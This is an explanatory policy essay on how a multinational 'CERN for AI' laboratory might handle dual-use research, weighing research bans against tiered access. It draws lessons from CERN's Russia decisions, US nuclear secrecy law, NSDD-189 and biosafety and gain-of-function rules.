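# Restricting Research or Grading Access: Dual-Use Policy for a CERN-Style AI Institution

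## The choice facing a shared AI laboratory

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed research institution for artificial intelligence that several countries would pay for and run together. The name comes from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for any one of them. Proposals differ on what the institution would do, but in all of them it would operate on a scale well beyond what a university could afford.

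Much AI research is dual-use, meaning that its results, methods or tools can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. A shared AI laboratory has two broad policies for handling such research. It can put some of the research off limits to everybody, or it can do the research and decide who may use its outputs.

### One tool, two uses

An AI system that finds software flaws can help both defenders and attackers. For example, it might read a program's source code, report a place where the program copies a message into a space too small for it, and write a test input that makes the program crash. The program's maintainers can use this report to fix the flaw, but an attacker can develop the test input into a way of breaking in. Which use prevails depends on who has the report first and how long everyone who runs the program takes to install the fix.

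Timing helps attackers once a program is released, because a fix has to reach every copy and an attacker needs only one copy that it has not reached. But if the maintainers find a flaw before release, they can remove it before anyone can attack it. The same system can therefore make the world's software safer or less safe, depending on who holds it and when, and inspecting the system alone will not show which.

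*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited code-scanning cyberweapons and the reinvention of dangerous chemicals as reasons for international bodies. AI for chemistry, like the flaw-finder, can help as well as harm, and the paper also credited AI systems with advancing drug discovery. It warned that many more people could gain harmful abilities because, by the estimates it cites, the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

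### What people mean by a CERN for AI

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the first public call for a CERN-style AI institution to 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised the idea at the AI for Good Global Summit. The founders of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE, began lobbying for a European version that same year, as Rüland recounts in *How to lobby for large international science projects*. The idea still has prominent supporters. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as artificial general intelligence came near, as quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

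The label "CERN for AI" has been applied to different kinds of institution. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found overlapping and competing descriptions and sorted them into five concepts. Kevin Kohler, a technology-policy specialist at the Simon Institute, compiled an overview, *CERN for AI*, in 2024, and a more recent catalogue from the institute reportedly counts 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. For dual-use policy, it is most useful to divide the proposals by whether the laboratory would hold computers, a powerful model of its own, or other people's models.

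A shared computing centre is the most modest version. The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, worried that private companies dominate AI research, recommended a facility that would give academics computing power and data, Science|Business reported. On its *CERN for AI* page, CLAIRE likewise calls for publicly owned and operated infrastructure, along with cutting-edge research. Users of such a centre would mostly choose the research questions themselves, so the dual-use problem arises when they apply for access. One team may want to model proteins for a vaccine and another to train a flaw-finder, but the operator sees two requests for compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

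Control over computing hardware gives the operator a strong way to restrict use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects, so whoever runs them can shut a user out, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. But the operator loses this control once the user has taken the finished model away. The paper also notes that governing through hardware is limited because some specialised models need little compute but still have dangerous abilities. An operator that looks only at the size of a request will miss these, so it also has to ask what the project is for.

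Rüland reports an objection to the European plan from members of ELLIS, a rival network of AI researchers that preferred a distributed design. They argue that AI computing, unlike a particle collider, need not sit in one place. They may well be right about the engineering, but the choice of design matters less for dual-use policy. A network of ten centres would still have to decide which projects run, and it would have to control access at ten sites instead of one.

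More ambitious proposals would have the laboratory build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time. Future of Life Institute (2024) described a megaproject that would centralize frontier training runs in one facility and distribute the models under the supervision of a separate international agency. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers build such models jointly because, by its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%.

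A shared AI laboratory would find it much harder to confine the dangerous ability to a separate project. A model that writes and repairs code well has learned much of what it needs to find flaws in code, so a ban on flaw-finding research does not keep the skill out. The laboratory can train the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run and alter the model. Ho and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for what they called a Frontier AI Collaborative. Because general-purpose systems are dual-use, the Collaborative might struggle to distribute them widely, which was its purpose.

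In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, addresses the problem by proposing an order for the work. The partners would first reach the top of RAND's five-step scale, which rates how strong an attacker a laboratory can stop from stealing its model weights. They would then agree on a safety plan, and only after that increase capabilities and distribute "distilled" versions, smaller models that reproduce part of a larger one's ability. He argues that if the partners pool their insights on capabilities first, someone will probably steal the result. He also suggests dividing the algorithmic secrets among staff so that a single leak or defection gives away less, but concedes that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. He presents the plan as a sketch, and it assumes willing governments and companies.

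A safety research centre would study the frontier models that companies make rather than build its own. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says it would need its own computing, privileged access to the companies' best models, and access to the data used to train them. Since the centre would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, it would depend on the companies to share information, and voluntary promises of access may not mean much unless they are backed by law. Ho and colleagues had the same concern about their version, the AI Safety Project, and added that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the models.

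Even a safety centre faces the dual-use problem, for two reasons. First, designing a good test may require a copy of the model, and Chatham House relays the fear that such copies would hurt the companies commercially and spread a model before anyone has tested it properly. Research into a model's inner workings may be easier to accommodate, since it can often do without the latest models. Second, the findings themselves can be misused. To show that a model can help with an attack, a tester has to get it to do so, and a full account of how a safeguard failed also shows readers how to get past it until the developer repairs it.

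### The two policies

A research restriction bars everyone from doing, funding or publishing certain kinds of research. Tiered access allows the research but sets different levels of access to compute, models, data or results, depending on the risk and on vetting. Vetting means checking a person's or organisation's identity, affiliation, purpose and safeguards before granting access.

For the flaw-finder, a restriction might bar the laboratory from training systems to turn software flaws into working attacks. The laboratory would then refuse a hospital's security team, a university and a defence ministry alike. Under tiered access, the laboratory would train the system, let vetted maintainers of widely used software query it, and record their queries. Everyone else would get a version that will not write attacks.

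The wording of real rulebooks often blurs the two policies. A rule grades access if a different applicant with the same project could get a different answer; otherwise, it restricts research. A ban on publishing attack code is a restriction, even though it applies to results rather than experiments. A rule that sends the same code to affected software makers now and to the public in six months is tiered access. Some rules are borderline, such as a top access grade for which nobody ever qualifies, which is in practice a restriction. A capability threshold, a level of measured dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin to apply, can trigger either policy, so its presence does not show which one a laboratory has chosen.

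Each policy rests on a judgement that can be wrong. To restrict research, someone has to identify the dangerous class of work before it is done, and define it narrowly enough that the ban does not also cover defensive research. Tiered access allows the dangerous results to be produced, so safety depends on vetting the people who can use them and keeping them secure from everyone else.

### What a laboratory can grade

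A shared laboratory with tiered access would have at least six kinds of access to grade separately. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, propose that countries co-own compute, data, models, evaluation and applications, which suggests several of them. The grades in the table below are illustrative. The last column matters most for dual-use work because it shows how much control the laboratory keeps after granting access.

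| What the laboratory grades | A lower and a higher grade | What it can take back later |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A state joins open projects only; a state also joins sensitive ones | Future participation, though its scientists keep what they have learned |
| Compute | A small allotment for a student; a large training run for a vetted team | The running job and all future time |
| Queries to a model | A version that refuses risky requests; a version that answers them | The account, but no answer it has already sent |
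| Model weights | Study on the laboratory's own machines; a copy to take away | Access on its machines, but no copy that has left |
| Training data | Analysis inside a closed system; a full download | Access inside the system, but no downloaded file |
| Results | A public summary; the full method for vetted readers | Nothing that a reader has already seen |

The closed system in the fifth row is a secure research environment, in which approved users analyse sensitive data without taking a copy away. Weights can be kept in the same kind of environment. The laboratory could never recall weights once it had released copies, but it can shut off access to a system it runs. This arrangement is somewhat less convenient for researchers.

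Membership is the only grade that sorts whole countries rather than people and projects. CERN offers a precedent for using it as a control. Chatham House notes that CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An AI laboratory would have to decide which countries to admit from the start. Swissinfo reports that the European Commission has EU countries in mind for its version, and that the EU already excludes non-members from strategic projects in fields such as cyber security. *Building CERN for AI*, a European design from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers of membership to widen participation while protecting sensitive technology.

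A laboratory can set each grade of access separately. It could let thousands of people query a model but only twenty study its weights. It could give a doctoral student generous computing time for work on crop disease but no access to the data behind a model that designs proteins. A project also doesn't need the highest grade of access to everything. For example, the maintainers who want the flaw-finder's reports don't need its weights.

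### Why the laboratory cannot put the choice off

A private company can avoid much of this by withholding its models and selling only their outputs, and a national weapons laboratory can classify its work. A shared public laboratory can do neither because of the promises it has made.

A shared AI laboratory owes its members openness. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, and advocates borrow its name partly for that reputation. CAIRNE's list of reasons for CERN's success, which appears in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, includes exclusively public funding and independence from industry and from any single nation. In Il Riformista's *CERN per l'IA* interview, Stefania Bonaldi, who is responsible for innovation policy in Italy's Democratic Party, calls AI a common good that needs public infrastructure and more democratic access to computing,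 at an estimated initial cost of 700 million to a billion a year. Governments that spend this much taxpayers' money will want their own scientists to be able to use the laboratory.

A shared laboratory would also hold things worth stealing. Frontier model weights are the most obvious example, but a computing centre would store its users' models, and a safety centre would store companies' secrets and a collection of working attacks. Concentrating these resources in one place is the economic argument for a shared laboratory, but it also makes the laboratory a better target.

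The members of a shared AI laboratory do not fully trust one another, and some advocates see this as the reason to build it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a laboratory that the two main rivals would back jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists constraining the power of any individual country as one advantage of an international project. A laboratory designed to stop any member from taking the technology for itself has to decide what each member's staff may see. Chatham House doubts that the politics are favourable and thinks that founding an international body is arguably harder now than in the years after the Second World War.

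A laboratory with no policy on dual-use work would still be deciding who gets access to it. If it publishes everything, it gives its flaw-finding tool to every attacker as well as every member. If its managers withhold sensitive results case by case, they are running tiered access without rules, and any member denied access will suspect favouritism.

Written rules do not remove that suspicion either. At CERN each member state has one vote and, according to Chatham House, a simple majority decides. If an AI laboratory copied this arrangement, a majority of members could set the access grades of the rest, and a government whose nationals were placed in the second grade would question its financial contribution. Restricting the research avoids this dispute because it binds all members equally. But it also leaves them all without the shared flaw-finder, while any member with a strong national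 programme can build its own.

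## CERN and secrecy in nuclear physics

CERN's founders chose to restrict the research. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members that wanted nuclear weapons built them in their own national programmes. Britain had tested its first bomb nine months before the convention was signed, and France tested one in February 1960.

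The United States, which was not a member of CERN, made the weapons side of the same science secret by law. Planners who model an AI laboratory on CERN are considering only the part of nuclear physics that was open.

### What Article II rules out

Whether the military clause applies depends on the purpose of the work. CERN is to have "no concern with work for military requirements", so it cannot take on a project for an army. But a physicist does not break the rule if their published results later help an arms maker.

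A second limit in the same article, which probably matters more in practice, confines CERN to a short list of activities. These are chiefly running laboratories for research on high-energy particles, along with theory, cosmic rays, training and scientific exchange. A proposal to design a warhead would fall outside that list regardless of whom it was for.

The Convention requires member states to help people and scientific information move between them, but lets them withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Britain could therefore join without opening its weapons laboratories to the other members.

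Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* describes scientists looking for new ways to get large equipment and statesmen looking for a field in which a joint effort could produce results. Particle physics suited both groups, and no government needed to keep it secret from other governments.

### Who may work at CERN

CERN has several grades of participation for states, which differ mostly in financial contributions and voting rights. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, 25 member states contribute to its costs and sit on its Council, and existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one. Eleven countries, including India, Pakistan and Ukraine, are associate members. Japan and the United States are observers for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator. Dozens of other countries, including China and Iran, have cooperation agreements.

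Most scientists at CERN are visiting "users" employed by a university or institute. Under CERN's *General Conditions* for experiments, these home institutions form the collaboration and are responsible for the teams they send. CERN (2025) counted 12,406 users at the end of 2024. By location of home institute, the United States had 2,101, more than any member state, while China had 472 and Iran had 18. A country's grade is therefore a poor guide to whether its scientists can take part.

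Experiments go through a separate process, described in CERN's *Experiment Committees*. A team submits its proposal to a scientific committee after the necessary cost, machine time, equipment and staff have been assessed. The committee makes a recommendation, and the Research Board makes the final decision. CERN's description mentions no check for misuse. A laboratory confined to particle physics can manage without one, but an AI laboratory that copied the procedure would have to add it.

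### Russia after 2022

CERN began to exclude people by country only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 8 March, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and barred new collaborations with Russian institutions (CERN, *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council*, 2022). On 25 March, it stopped giving association contracts to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records these steps and the Council's intention to let the agreement with Russia expire at the end of its five-year term.

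In December 2023, the Council confirmed its decision to end cooperation with Belarus and Russia. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, the dates that CERN (2023) had announced. The Council had taken 12 days to suspend Russia's observer status and about a month to stop admitting newcomers, but existing participants kept some access for 33 months.

The rule was based on employer rather than nationality. A Russian physicist at a German university could stay, while anyone working for a Moscow institute had to leave or find another employer. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024), the fullest account of how CERN handled individuals, reports that CERN's managers helped people look for new posts, giving priority to those who could not safely return to Russia and those who were essential to the accelerator or the experiments.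 About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN data for a year to finish their theses.

Counts of the people affected vary. Physics Today counts about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia before the invasion, but several hundred of them were from an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, that the decision did not cover. In September 2024 a CERN spokesman told AFP that fewer than 500 would have to stop, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) gives a figure of some 350 by the final day. The number probably fell because people changed employers or left as the deadline approached.

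The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna was the hardest case. CERN treats it as an international organisation because it has 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN, but critics consider it effectively Russian. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of the LHC experiments, told Physics Today that nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia, and that it works with at least 78 Russian institutes under foreign sanctions. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, alleges that some of JINR's research has military uses. CERN's spokesman replied that CERN and its partners do only peaceful research together and that relations with JINR were now symbolic.

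In June 2024 the Council voted on whether to end the JINR agreement. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a republished investigation by the outlet T-invariant, reports that 13 of the 23 member states voted to end it. The motion failed because it needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes. Swissinfo found that only Hungary clearly opposed it, while many others abstained. Most Council decisions need only a simple majority, but under the two-thirds rule an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. A few hesitant governments could therefore keep an institute's access open even though most members wanted to close it.

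JINR's access is limited but more than symbolic. CERN allows no new joint projects and admits only JINR scientists who were already involved. Even so, CERN counted 305 users from JINR at the end of 2024, more than from 18 of its 25 current member countries.

Physics Today reports that after the break with Russia, CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, plus 50 million in equipment and other contributions to upgrades. The teams also had to transfer know-how from the people who were leaving. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, thought they had managed this in most cases.

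Russia gained some of the physicists CERN lost. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of Russia's Kurchatov Institute, called their return a "gift" and, according to Meduza, forbade his staff to keep their access to CERN by joining JINR. In RIA Novosti's *В РАН рассказали о программе трудоустройства физиков, вернувшихся из ЦЕРН* (2026), the head of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that a programme to employ the returning physicists would start that year. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, warned in Physics Today that young physicists cut off from CERN might put their skills to work for Russia's military.

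Other shared projects chose differently. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia still had a role in ITER, the international fusion reactor project in France.

The Russia case is better evidence about politics than about dual-use risk, because the Council acted in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and did not claim in its resolutions that particle physics had become dangerous in Russian hands. Russian physicists lost their place in the experiments and early access to the data, but they can still read everything CERN publishes. An AI laboratory that needed to cut off a hostile government's access to a model could not wait 33 months for a contract to expire, so its agreements would need a clause allowing immediate suspension.

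### Secret from the moment of discovery

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear data secret by default. Ordinarily, an official classifies a document after deciding that its release would harm national security. Under the Act, all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power was "Restricted Data", which stayed secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

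Lawyers call such information "born secret". Suppose a university physicist with no government money and no security clearance works out a better way to set off a bomb. Under the Act, the idea is Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even if no official has seen it. The physicist may break the law by sending it to a colleague.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this principle but allowed a civilian nuclear industry. It let private companies own reactors under licence, and the Commission began giving companies permits to see the Restricted Data they needed for civil work. The Act also required the Commission to keep reviewing which data it could release.

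Weapons research continued on a large scale in the government's own laboratories under the secrecy rules, and staff with the right clearance and a need to know could see the results. In effect, the Acts set up tiered access, with very strict limits on the top grade. CERN's military clause, by contrast, applies to every applicant.

The 1946 Act also stopped the exchange of weapons information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project and whose government expected the partnership to continue. Britain then built its own bomb, and the United States resumed close cooperation only in 1958. Partners in an AI laboratory would run a similar risk if one country hosted the models and later passed a secrecy law.

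### The Progressive case

The main court test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining the principle of the hydrogen bomb. He said he had worked it out from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government sued to stop publication. It argued that an article assembled from public facts could still be Restricted Data, because the combination might reveal what the separate pieces did not.

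Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one faster. He reasoned that a ban, if mistaken, would limit the magazine's freedom to publish, but that publication could not be undone.

The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, its supporters found reports with related information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then described similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right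 to free speech. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn.

An order against one publisher could not keep secret an idea that other people could work out. The failure may not have done much damage, however. No public evidence shows that any country built a hydrogen bomb with the help of either text. Even after secrecy failed, a reader who understood the principle would still have needed special materials, years of engineering and a working fission bomb to set off the reaction.

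### Classified or open

The US government eventually adopted a much simpler rule for research outside the nuclear category. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from open American science. In 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it opened. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson recommended that year that most university research stay open, but accepted a small grey area in which the government might ask to see a paper before publication. Cryptography already had a voluntary review of that kind.

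President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, created no intermediate category between classified and open research. It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over such research, the government must classify it. The government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, except where a statute allows.

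This rule is attractive because researchers can know before they begin whether their work will be restricted. A professor who takes an unclassified grant can recruit foreign students and promise them publications. A middle category would let an official decide at the end of a project that the results were too sensitive to publish. The rule also requires the government to pay for clearances and secure buildings if it wants secrecy.

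NSDD-189's either-or rule has always had limits. Export-control statutes still apply, and a US university that lets a sponsor withhold results can lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research. The directive also does not cover research that a company funds itself. An AI company can keep a model secret, publish a paper about it and sell access to some customers without the government classifying anything.

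Tiered access falls between open publication and classification, an option the directive removed. If a shared AI laboratory gave vetted maintainers a full report on a software flaw but gave the public only a summary, it would be restricting unclassified results. An American university that joined with federal money would want to know whether the work still counted as fundamental research. Classifying the report would make it harder to use, because many maintainers of important software are volunteers in other countries with no security clearance.

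### Whether AI research separates in the same way

CERN gave up little by banning military work because its physics had already moved away from weapons. The Convention provided for two initial accelerators, one reaching 600 million electronvolts and the other more than 10 billion. The neutrons released when a uranium nucleus splits carry about 2 million electronvolts on average. Bomb designers needed measurements at these much lower energies, along with expertise in explosives and metals, and they had their own laboratories for both. Someone who learned everything from CERN's research would still have needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which took an industrial plant to make.

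The separation did not exist at first. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold measurements of how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski, who later wrote the account of CERN's origins, published theirs in *Nature* that April. The measurement mattered for both power stations and bombs, so a rule against military work would not have covered it. American physicists organised a voluntary system for withholding such papers in 1940.

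General-purpose AI resembles nuclear physics in 1939 more than particle physics in 1953. A team that trains a model to repair code would comply with CERN's military clause, even though the same skill helps attackers. The material barrier is also weaker. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, a barrier somewhat like the need for an enrichment plant, but a thief who copies the finished weights doesn't need that compute.

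Some military AI work can be separated from civilian research. Fitting a model into a missile's guidance system, or training it on secret radar recordings, requires data and equipment that a civilian laboratory has no reason to hold. A shared laboratory could refuse such projects with little effect on the rest of its research. It could also refuse defence ministry funding, which would help its reputation even if it did little to limit what the models could do.

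The duty to publish is the harder part of Article II to copy. At CERN it fits well with the ban on military work, since the laboratory has little that an army would want to keep secret. In an AI laboratory the two rules could conflict. The laboratory might reject a defence ministry's request for an automated hacking tool, then publish a general model that the ministry, or a criminal group, could adapt for the same purpose. An AI laboratory could keep most of Article II if it avoided frontier models, but if it trained them it would have to withhold some results.

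European governments have accepted such limits in a shared research body before. Six of them founded Euratom, the atomic energy community, in 1957, and five of those six had also helped to found CERN. In 1958, Euratom adopted a security system with four grades of secrecy for information from its research programme whose disclosure could harm a member's defence. These grades determine only who may read information, and an AI laboratory would have to grade other kinds of access as well.

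## Restrictions on classes of experiment in biology

The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 continued their experiments. In July 1974, eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University went further and published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that no law forbade.

Both kinds of experiment used recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not naturally have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and Berg's group feared that an altered strain might escape and spread.

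### From moratorium to graded containment

The moratorium lasted seven months, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories observed it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to let most of the work go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists still wanted to defer a few experiments, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

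The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this agreement into its Guidelines of June 1976, which set four levels of physical containment and prohibited six classes of experiment. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978 and had dropped the list of banned experiments by 1982, but it kept case-by-case review for the few that still worried it.

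One reason for the change was an experiment of the type that Berg's letter had asked scientists not to do. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists working under the strictest containment put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less able to infect the mice than the virus was. A permanent ban would have prevented this experiment, which showed that the fear was exaggerated.

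The early rules also sorted experiments partly by where the DNA came from, which had odd results. In 1978 two American teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to copy DNA from human cells. That required the highest containment, so the group flew to a suitable laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination with rat DNA spoiled the work. Genentech, a young Californian company, and its partners assembled the gene chemically and made the insulin first. Synthetic DNA faced lighter rules, and the Guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, so Genentech's team could do the work in California.

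### What the biosafety levels control

The four levels of the 1976 Guidelines developed into the biosafety levels that laboratories use today.

| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | An ordinary bench, hand-washing |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Limited entry; cabinets for work that may throw droplets into the air |
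| 3 | Agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, two sets of doors, respiratory protection |
| 4 | Agents of life-threatening disease, such as Ebola virus | An isolated zone; air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets; decontamination of everything that leaves |

Biosafety levels fit the definition of tiered access better than that of a research restriction. Two universities can propose the same tuberculosis study, and only the one with a level 3 laboratory may do it. However, access depends far more on the building and its staff's training than on who the researchers are or what they intend.

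The levels also affect what a laboratory must report. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions must tell the agency immediately about even a possible exposure at level 3 or 4, but only about an overt exposure at level 2. The comparison accompanies a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the draft would cover natural disease agents as well as genetically modified ones, and would remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk work. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research, including work funded by others.

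High-containment laboratories have spread faster than rules about what people may do in them. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen High-containment Laboratory Governance*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites a mapping study that found 110 biosafety level 4 laboratories in 34 countries in 2024, up from 13 in 2000, and estimated that there were 3,500 level 3 laboratories. The study found no national guidance on dual-use research or responsible science in 131 of the 143 countries with level 3 laboratories, though SIPRI cautions that some governments may have internal rules that outsiders can't see.

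Containment protects against accidents. A level 4 laboratory can keep a virus from escaping, but its staff can still email the virus's genetic sequence to a journal. This limits what an AI laboratory, even one modelled on level 4, can borrow from the system, because nearly everything it would want to contain is information.

### The ferret experiments

The weakness became obvious in 2011, when two teams changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread without help. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu virus. NIH had helped fund both projects.

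The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which genetic changes to watch for in birds. Their work is the best-known example of gain-of-function research, which alters an infectious agent in ways that may make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts.

In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. It wanted the full details to go only to people who needed them, such as public health officials. The board improvised this tiered access to results after the work was finished, and nobody had a system for running it. The results were unclassified, and NSDD-189 has no category between open and classified research. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be ready in time and favoured full publication.

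The board looked at revised manuscripts in March. It backed Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both papers appeared in full within three months. The Dutch government had insisted that sending Fouchier's paper abroad required an export licence, which he obtained under protest.

In *The Fauci factor*, Simon Wain-Hobson complains that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began, and that the government commissioned a large study only after the controversy. He is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against this kind of research, and his account is one-sided. But the timing did matter, because by the time the board met, the viruses already existed and both teams knew how to make them, so the board could only address publication.

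Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012 to let the argument cool. It lasted about a year.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

The US government imposed its own pause after a series of accidents. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency discovered it had sent out a sample of a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. On 17 October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them through the air.

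Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects. NIH then let almost half of them continue, making exceptions for five projects on flu and five on MERS.

The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a review framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A funding agency had to send any proposal it thought likely to create such a pathogen to a departmental panel, which would weigh the risks and benefits before the agency decided whether to fund the project. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development.

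By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. Very little research of this kind may have existed, or agency staff may not have been referring it. Because the panel saw only what the agencies sent, we cannot tell which from its small caseload. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2023 that the framework gave no standard for deciding when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated".

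### From two categories to a prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the framework and older rules on dual-use research with a single policy that required review of two categories of research but banned neither. Category 1 covered experiments on a long list of agents and toxins if the experiments could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine worrying results, such as resistance to treatment. The researcher's institution and the funding agency would review these experiments. Category 2 covered work expected to create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential, which also needed review at the level of the government department.

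The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready, which was due within 120 days. NIH told its researchers to identify affected work, and according to press reports that July it had flagged about 40 projects, some of them on tuberculosis. Reason (2025) found in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology.

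The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven results. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening immunity to it, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or large losses in agriculture.

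Research that might produce one of those results, but probably won't, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent review body has to examine it, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it. The applicant also has to submit a risk mitigation plan explaining how changes to the experiment will prevent the dangerous result. A plan for producing that result safely does not qualify. This is the clearest difference from Asilomar, because a better laboratory no longer makes a prohibited experiment acceptable.

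Researchers classify their own proposals, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition, the lead scientist has to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties give cautious researchers good reason to avoid some legitimate projects near the boundary.

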